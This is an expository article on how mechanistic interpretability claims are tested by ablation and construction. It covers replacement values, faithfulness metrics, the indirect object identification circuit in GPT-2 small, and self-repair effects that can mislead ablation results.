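# Testing mechanistic interpretability claims by ablation and by construction

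## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what would test it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers identify the parts of a network that contribute to a behaviour and try to state the procedure those parts carry out. In *Zoom In*, an early example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced small groups of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and argued that algorithms for detecting curves or dog heads could be worked out from the connections between those neurons. Researchers later applied the approach to language models.

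The usual alternative is behavioural evaluation, which means giving the model inputs and recording its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that results on a finite set of inputs do not settle which mechanism produced them. Such results therefore give limited grounds for predicting what the model will do on untested inputs. A correct description of the mechanism could give better grounds. Researchers can check a description by disabling parts of the network, or by building a network from the description and seeing whether it works.

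### Networks, transformers and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. These operations use weights, which stay the same for every input once training has ended, and produce activations, the intermediate results that change with the input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the training data, so no person chooses the weights. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

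Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the token and its position, then passes through a stack of layers. Components in each layer take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it.

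Attention heads, one of the two main types of component, move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the residual stream. Researchers say a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a weight matrix, apply a nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. Finally, another matrix converts the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

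Because components add to the stream, its final value is a plain sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and following an analysis by Elhage and colleagues from 2021, Barez and colleagues write it as

final stream = input encoding + sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output).

Each component's contribution is a separate term, which an experimenter can measure or replace without changing the other terms. The formula also lets us picture the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to a later one if the first one's output is part of the second one's input.

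A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers choose the size of the nodes. Olah and colleagues used individual neurons and combinations of neurons, joined by the weights between them. Work on language models has often used whole attention heads, and a circuit at that scale doesn't explain what happens within each head.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out a circuit of this coarser kind in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied how the model finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Their circuit has 26 heads, and since each matters only at certain positions in the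 sentence, it covers 1.1% of all pairings of a head with a position. The procedure they attribute to it has three steps:

1. Identify the names that have appeared (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Three main groups of heads correspond to these steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that John has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for "subject") use that information to steer later heads away from John. Name Mover Heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output.

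### The location claim and the algorithm claim

An account like this one contains a location claim, about which parts of the network produce the behaviour, and an algorithm claim, about the steps by which those parts produce it. In a simplified version of the account, the location claim is that two particular heads copy the name, and the algorithm claim is that they do so by first detecting which name is repeated. The location claim could be true even if the algorithm claim is false. On the sentence about Mary and John, the same two heads would also output "Mary" if they copied whichever name came first.

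*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the same distinction between the "where" and the "what" of an explanation. It defines an explanation as a pair (S, τ), where S is the circuit and τ maps activations in the circuit to values of the algorithm's variables. In the example, the algorithm has a variable for the repeated name, and τ would specify which activation patterns count as "John" and which as "Mary". The mapping is consistent if running the network forward a step and then applying τ always gives the same result as applying τ first and then running the algorithm forward a step. An algorithm claim in this sense covers the network's intermediate states as well as its final answers.

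Some interpretability researchers claim less than this. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain from input to behaviour, and be falsifiable. A claim that only locates the parts involved in a behaviour can meet the second condition but not the third, because it doesn't give the causal chain.

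The algorithm claim also has consequences that the location claim lacks. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the final clause. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that the model depends on repetition, but weaker evidence for the particular three steps, because other procedures that rely on repetition would also make these errors, and the researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

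### Necessity and sufficiency

Tests of a location claim usually ask about necessity and sufficiency. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the circuit is disabled. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. Let M be some measure of performance on the behaviour, averaged over many inputs. Then

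necessity = 1 − M(model with the circuit disabled) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(model with everything else disabled) / M(full model).

Neither property implies the other. Suppose a behaviour depends on two separate paths through a network, M is 1 when the behaviour is fully present and 0 when it is absent, and disabling a path removes its contribution entirely. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways the paths can combine. With an OR gate, either path is enough; with an AND gate, both must work; and with an ADDER gate, each contributes a share, assumed here to be half.

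| How the paths combine | Necessity of path 1 | Sufficiency of path 1 | Necessity of both paths together | Sufficiency of both paths together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR case, path 1 is sufficient but not necessary, because path 2 still produces the behaviour when path 1 is removed. In the AND case, path 1 is necessary but not sufficient, because the behaviour also requires path 2.

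The difference affects which circuits a search will find. Researchers generally want the smallest circuit that passes their test. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient circuit includes only one path of each OR gate, so a search for it can discard half of a mechanism and still get a perfect score. A search for the smallest set of parts whose removal destroys the behaviour has the opposite fault, because it needs only one path of each AND gate. Their derivation assumes that the gate connects directly to the output, and gates in a trained network are only approximately of one type. But redundancy of the OR kind does occur. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over their role.

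High scores on both measures are also easy to obtain if a circuit can be any size, because the whole network is necessary and sufficient for everything it does. A circuit is informative only if it is a small part of the model. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

The last two columns of the table bear on the algorithm claim. A circuit containing both paths scores 1 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency whether the paths form an OR, an AND or an ADDER, so these scores do not distinguish between the three algorithms. Disabling the paths one at a time does. Ablation therefore gives some evidence about the algorithm, but it mostly shows how the parts depend on one another, not the content of the signals that pass between them. In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads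 could steer later heads away from John by passing on his name or his position in the sentence, and removing the heads would do damage in either case. Wang and colleagues had to construct inputs that kept some signals intact and reversed others before they could establish that the heads use both, and position more.

### Disabling parts and building from the explanation

In an ablation test, the researcher runs the trained network on an input, replaces the output of chosen components with an uninformative value (zero, an average, or the value from another input), and measures how much the behaviour changes. Disabling the circuit tests whether it is necessary, and disabling everything else tests whether it is sufficient. If the location claim is right, the behaviour should collapse in the first case and persist in the second.

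In a construction test, the researcher builds a network, or part of one, from the explanation alone, without using the trained weights, and checks whether it behaves as the explanation predicts. This requires more precision than a verbal account, because a claim such as "the heads detect the repeated name" has to become a definite set of weights. A step that the account left out is likely to make the network fail. In an early case, Olah and colleagues set by hand all the weights of a circuit for detecting curves, following their understanding of the one in InceptionV1. The hand-set circuit mimicked the original detectors to a significant degree, and they counted this as one of seven arguments that the original neurons detect curves.

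Sharkey and colleagues list ways to validate an explanation, including using it to predict the effects of ablating components and to make replacement parts for the original network. They think the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions and that such checks are overdue.

The two tests leave different things unverified. Ablation acts on the real model, but it may provide little evidence about the algorithm. When Wang and colleagues disabled everything outside their circuit, they still obtained 87% of the model's performance, measured by the gap between the two names' logits. That figure depends on which heads they kept, so it would have been the same if they had described what those heads do incorrectly or not at all.

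Construction tests the proposed algorithm in a different network from the trained one. If the built network works, the algorithm can produce the behaviour, but the trained network may still do something else. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock) using a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. Someone could have guessed that the transformer used ordinary sums and carries, as a person might, and built a network to do that. The built network could have added correctly on every input even though the guess about the trained model was wrong.

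## Ablation: removing parts and keeping only the circuit

An ablation test produces a score, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues obtained for their circuit in GPT-2 small. To compute it, the researcher must choose what to substitute for a component's output, how finely to divide the network, whether to disable the circuit or everything else, and how to measure the result. There is no standard procedure, and when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven earlier studies in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), they found that no two had made all the same choices.

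### The replacement value

Let a(x) be a component's output on input x. The table below lists the values that can replace a(x), where E is an average and x′ is another input from a reference dataset.

| Method | Value that replaces a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | E[a(x′)], the average output over the reference dataset |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), the output on one input picked at random |
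| Counterfactual ablation | a(π(x)), where π(x) is a copy of x without the detail that matters for the task |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions |

For the sentence about Mary and John, π(x) could be the same sentence with three unrelated names in it.

Zero and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Suppose a head outputs 6 for sentences in the past tense and 4 for sentences in the present tense, averaging 5. The later layers work properly only if they receive at least 3 from this head, and the task doesn't depend on tense. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, the behaviour doesn't change, and the head looks irrelevant. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, a value the head never produces, and the behaviour collapses. Both measurements are correct, because the head's output carries no useful information about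 the particular sentence but supplies a constant that the later layers depend on.

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation for this reason. They considered zero an arbitrary value, and ablating with it gave them noisy results. But mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference dataset, so they also had to choose the dataset. In every sentence of their task, one name appears twice. Averaging over such sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template, so that each position had the same grammatical role in every sentence being averaged.

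Resampling has a different drawback, which is that it can give later layers misleading information. Suppose now that the head outputs 6 when the first name is the right answer and 4 when the second one is. Mean ablation sends 5, which favours neither name. Resampling sends 6 or 4 at random, so on about half the sentences the later layers receive the output for the wrong name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Only the effect of deletion reflects what the component contributed.

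Their own method, optimal ablation, keeps spoofing to a minimum. It uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the full model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The damage from a random choice is the average of the damage from each constant it might pick, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. If resampling does more damage than a*, the excess must therefore come from spoofing, since both methods delete everything the component conveyed about the input.

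On the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. This suggests that the replacement value caused most of the damage measured by these three methods. Counterfactual ablation came closest, with optimal ablation doing 88.9% as much damage, but it requires a matched sentence for every input, and such pairs are hard to construct for less artificial behaviours. Optimal ablation can also miss a component's contribution, because a constant fitted to the task can supply information common to all the task's inputs, such as that the next word should be a name. A head that supplies only this information would seem unimportant, as it would under mean ablation.

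### Nodes, edges and token positions

When a researcher ablates a node, such as an attention head, every later component receives the replacement value. Ablating an edge sends the replacement to only one of those components, and the others still receive the head's real output. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ablate an edge by subtracting the head's real output from the receiving component's input and adding the replacement, which works because the residual stream is a sum. Causal scrubbing uses a still finer unit, the complete path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

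Researchers can also choose the token positions at which to keep a head. A head that detects repeated names does so at the second "John", so they can keep it there and ablate it at every other position. This is a stricter test than keeping the head everywhere, because the circuit cannot benefit from anything the head does elsewhere in the sentence.

### Removing and restoring

The tests of necessity and sufficiency also work in reverse. The researcher runs the model on an altered prompt that does not produce the behaviour and restores some components to the activations they had on the ordinary prompt.

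| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the location claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour fails |
| Ordinary | Ablate everything else | The behaviour survives |
| Altered | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Altered | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

Miller and colleagues distinguish ablating everything outside a circuit from restoring the circuit's activations. Components outside the circuit also receive the restored activations and can transmit them, so a circuit that lacks an essential connection might still pass the test. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks these routes.

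Researchers have used restoration to find where a model stores facts. They give GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". They then restore the original values in one group of layers at a time and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Li and Janson repeated this with an optimal constant in place of the noise. With noise, the best group of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% of the lost probability. With the constant, layers 30–34 recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15–23 fell from an average of 7.0% to 1.7%. The method of corrupting the prompt therefore affected how precisely they could locate the behaviour. One likely reason is that the noise removed less information about the subject, since the average probability of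 the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant.

### The metric and the faithfulness ratio

Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. This ignores every other word in the vocabulary. Accuracy, the share of prompts the model gets right, can be defined with or without those other words. GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, yet *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives its accuracy on the task as 79.7%. The lower figure is probably the share of prompts where the correct name ranks above every other token. Wang and colleagues found that the model gives the correct name a probability of only 49% on average, so a word other than the two names could rank first in some sentences.

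Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)),

where P comes from the full model and Q from the circuit. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "the" 0.2, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both have the same first choice and the same accuracy, but the KL divergence is 0.09. It also penalises a circuit for being more confident than the model, whereas a high logit difference can look like success.

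To turn a metric into a faithfulness score, researchers compare the circuit with the full model. A plain ratio of the two gives the circuit credit for performance that would remain with no circuit at all. The normalised version subtracts that baseline:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated).

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.3 for the circuit alone and 0.5 with everything ablated. Then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The plain ratio, 3.3 / 4.0, would be 0.825, but under that measure an empty circuit would score 0.125 instead of 0.

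The baseline depends on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, another language model, that recalls which of three sports a named athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the rate of random guessing. When they used resampling instead, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

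### The indirect object identification circuit

The name task that Wang and colleagues studied is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". They generated their sentences from 15 templates, drawing names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 words. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 of these sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

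They traced the circuit backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. On an IOI sentence, they replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen receiver. They held the other heads at their original values and recorded the fall in the logit difference. With the output as the receiver, they found the three heads that contributed most to predicting the right name. They then used those heads' queries as the receiver and continued back through the network. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

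| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the record left by the Previous Token Heads to signal the repetition |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
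| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name to the output if the Name Mover Heads are disabled |

The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is good for the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for various names through the part of each head that determines what it writes, then converted the result to logits. More than 95% of the time, the input name was among the top five output tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also showed that giving the S-Inhibition Heads the wrong position for "John" reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while swapping the two names in the signal reduced it only to 1.77.

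The Backup Name Mover Heads, an example of self-repair, are a looser group. Wang and colleagues chose these eight because each had an effect above 2% once the regular Name Mover Heads were removed, a threshold they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like Name Mover Heads, and one tends to copy "John".

The circuit also contains no MLP layers, but Wang and colleagues left them all running when they tested it. When they disabled every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the wrong name got a higher logit than the correct one. The 87% score therefore measures the 26 heads together with all the MLP layers, and the explanation doesn't cover what those layers do in the task.

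### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference with all heads outside the circuit C mean-ablated, and let F(M) be the average for the full model M.

**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which gives the 87%. This ratio doesn't subtract a baseline, but the baseline should be close to zero here because activations averaged over unrelated names carry no information that favors Mary over John.

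Faithfulness was easy to achieve. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the Negative and Backup Name Mover Heads and with fewer heads from some other classes. Its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. A researcher using only this test would have had no reason to look for the other half of the full circuit's heads.

**Completeness** is meant to catch such omissions. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. A circuit with only one of two redundant paths is faithful, but removing that path from both the circuit and the model leaves the model with the other path and the circuit with neither.

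A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The circuit and the model had similar scores for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, while the 13-head circuit did visibly worse. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time, each time choosing the head that changed the circuit's score most from a small random selection. For some of the resulting sets, the circuit's and model's scores differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56. One such set consisted of two Name Mover Heads, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. The circuit fails the completeness test on these sets, but because they mix heads from several classes, it is hard to tell what the circuit is missing.

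**Minimality** tests whether the circuit includes unnecessary heads. For each head v, there must be some set K of other heads such that removing v along with K changes the circuit's score compared with removing K alone. For example, removing head 8.10 after the other three S-Inhibition Heads lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the standard was low because the researchers could pick a favourable K for each head and accepted any change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. For two of the Backup Name Mover Heads, the change was only 0.04.

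### How the score depends on the procedure

In 2024 Miller and colleagues remeasured the faithfulness of the same circuit using different procedures. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as particular connections at particular positions, but had tested it by ablating nodes. Node ablation keeps all the connections among the retained heads, including ones the explanation leaves out, which can inflate a score. Here, though, testing edges gave substantially higher scores than testing nodes. When the test specified both edges and token positions, which is closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it probably lacks something that normally weakens that preference.

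Other changes also affected the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at all token positions lowered the score. Sentences with the repeated name first scored higher than those with it second. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. The original study had used about seven per template.

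The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing sentence by sentence also raised the score on the real data. On a few sentences, the circuit's logit difference was tens of thousands of percent of the full model's, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero.

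Some of this variation arises because the procedures test different claims. Zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were set by a compiler to calculate what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation method and the metric. This argument convincingly justifies results that depend on the replacement value. It is less convincing for results that depend on the size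 of the reference dataset, which has no bearing on what the circuit is supposed to do.

Li and Janson think optimal ablation is preferable to other methods. They used a search algorithm to look for better IOI circuits than the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, it found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower KL divergence from the model than the hand-found circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-found one by only 29%. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since a circuit studied in such detail ought to score well. But that assumes the hand-found circuit is roughly right, which is what the ablation was supposed to establish.

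### Inputs on which the circuit fails

Even a circuit that is close to the model on average can behave quite unlike it on some sentences. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such cases by pairing each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 replacement sentences. For each of the million pairs, they resampled everything outside the circuit from the replacement sentence and computed the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. When they allowed only replacement sentences with the same place and object as the original, as earlier researchers had done when testing the circuit, the mean fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83.

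They defend the harsher test by arguing that the three-step algorithm doesn't use the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. But spoofing may explain part of the result. One of the worst cases was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", with activations from a sentence in which Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink. The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them", a natural way to finish the sentence about Daniel. The circuit also predicted "them" in seven of the other nine worst cases.

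The failures on the matched pairs are harder to explain away. In all ten of the worst cases listed for these pairs, the circuit favored the repeated name, which is the mistake the S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to prevent. In seven of the ten, that name does not occur in the replacement sentence, so it can't have come from there.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the failures involve a kiss or a necklace, and speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the pattern is loose. Among the ten worst mixed pairs, four sentences are about a kiss, two about a necklace and four about a basketball, and the dataset has only eight objects.

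A circuit for completing phrases like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year did better on the same test. Over matched pairs its divergence never exceeded 0.60, and even in the ten worst mixed cases its first choice agreed with the model's. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. About a thousand samples are therefore enough for a reasonable bound on near-worst performance, though the bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same templates.

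The IOI circuit can also be unfaithful to the full model by outperforming it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on sentences that mention Mary two or three times. The proposed algorithm removes every repeated name, so it should have no name left to output. The full model does perform worse on the version with two mentions, with a logit difference of 2.138 and a preference for the right name about 89% of the time. The circuit alone was almost always right on both versions, and its faithfulness was far above 1. This circuit-only test counts against the claimed algorithm, because the 26 heads evidently do something other than the three steps that Wang and colleagues attributed to them.

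These tests of the IOI circuit date from 2022 to 2024 and cover one small model. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still saw a need for standardised evaluation and proposed a single framework for judging mechanistic claims.

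## When ablation results mislead

An ablation can make an important part appear to do little, because later components may make up for its loss. It can also make a minor part appear essential if the replacement value disrupts components that would otherwise work. Even an accurate measurement of a part's contribution may reveal little about what the part computes.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much a component adds to a token's logit by itself, which is its direct effect. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the component's influence through later components. For an important component, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing it may also disrupt later components that use its output.

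In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time and recorded the logit of the model's top prediction. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer had been adding to it.

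In one case, researchers disabled attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the top token's logit by more than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers also helped restore the logit. They normally push it down, which the researchers call erasure, but they pushed it down less once the attention layer promoting that token was disabled.

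These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the disabled layer explained 92% of the variance in the response. Almost all of the response at that depth came from weaker erasure, so the 70% figure does not mean that other attention layers replaced 70% of the disabled layer's effect.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. However, self-repair can arise without dropout, since it also occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without it.

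Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They disabled each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other models. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

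Part of this self-repair requires no backup component at all. Before the final matrix, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. A head that favours the right token usually agrees with other components, so removing it tends to shorten the vector and lower the factor to S′. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If no later component responds,

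change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. For a head in Pythia-160M that illustrates the effect well, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

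Averaged across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. They had to cap each token's share between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as an upper estimate of rescaling's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. A researcher can prevent this rescaling by holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation.

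Later heads and MLP layers account for the rest of the repair and are harder to control for. Within an MLP layer, a few neurons often did much of the repair, mainly by weakening their erasure, but the neurons differed between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. This makes it difficult to make a fixed list of a model's backup parts and disable them in every experiment.

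In one explanation that Rushing and Nanda consider, several heads can do the same task, and each acts only if the task still needs doing. Removing the first head would then leave the task to the next one. The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small fit this explanation, because they sometimes copy names on ordinary text when nothing is disabled. Previous Token and Induction Heads do not appear to have such substitutes, though the evidence is anecdotal.

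Self-repair makes it harder to measure how much each part of a circuit contributes, but it interferes less with finding the circuit. A few heads usually have much larger effects than the others, so they still stand out when ablation understates their importance. Mistakes are more likely with borderline heads, especially if self-repair hides more of one head's effect than another's.

### Joint ablation and effects that do not add up

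Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the logit difference and a backup head B adds nothing. When a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises to 2.4. The logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.4, so the measured effect of ablating A is only 0.6.

Erasure can produce the same measurement. Suppose instead that a later component C subtracts 2.4 whenever A adds 3.0, and otherwise does nothing. The logit difference is 0.6 with A and 0 without it, so the effect of removing A is again 0.6. Self-repair, as defined above, is 2.4 in both cases. Removing both components at once distinguishes the two cases.

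| Removed | Logit difference with backup head B | Fall | Logit difference with eraser C | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | – | 0.6 | – |
| A only | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B or C only | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | −2.4 |
| Both | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the other head is a backup, ablating both heads removes all of the 3.0. If it is an eraser, ablating both removes only 0.6, so the small effect of removing A alone was a fair measure of the pair's contribution to the output.

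The table also shows why the effects of single ablations need not sum to the effect of a joint ablation. In the backup case, the single effects add up to 0.6, while the joint effect is 3.0. They would match only if each component contributed the same amount whether or not the other was present. The sum can also be too large. With an AND gate, removing either head has the full effect of 3.0, so the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. A list of single-ablation effects therefore does not give each head's share of the behaviour.

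Choosing which components to ablate together is difficult. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can narrow the choice by recording every component's direct effect before and after a single ablation, because a backup head's direct effect will rise. This method could still miss a backup that acts through other components. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the layer that compensated in their experiments restored only the logit or also information that later layers would have used. They thought that finding out would require ablating several layers.

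Removing more components also moves the network further from its normal operation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, cite a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that interaction effects in patching experiments grow with the distance between the original and substituted activations. Part of a large joint effect may therefore come from the substitution itself.

### Damage from unfamiliar activations

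Training fits a network's later layers to the activations that real inputs produce. An ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by 2.0. The additional drop of 1.5 could reflect the head's function if later heads used information from it. It could also mean that the replacement value disrupted those later heads, which would produce the same measured effect.

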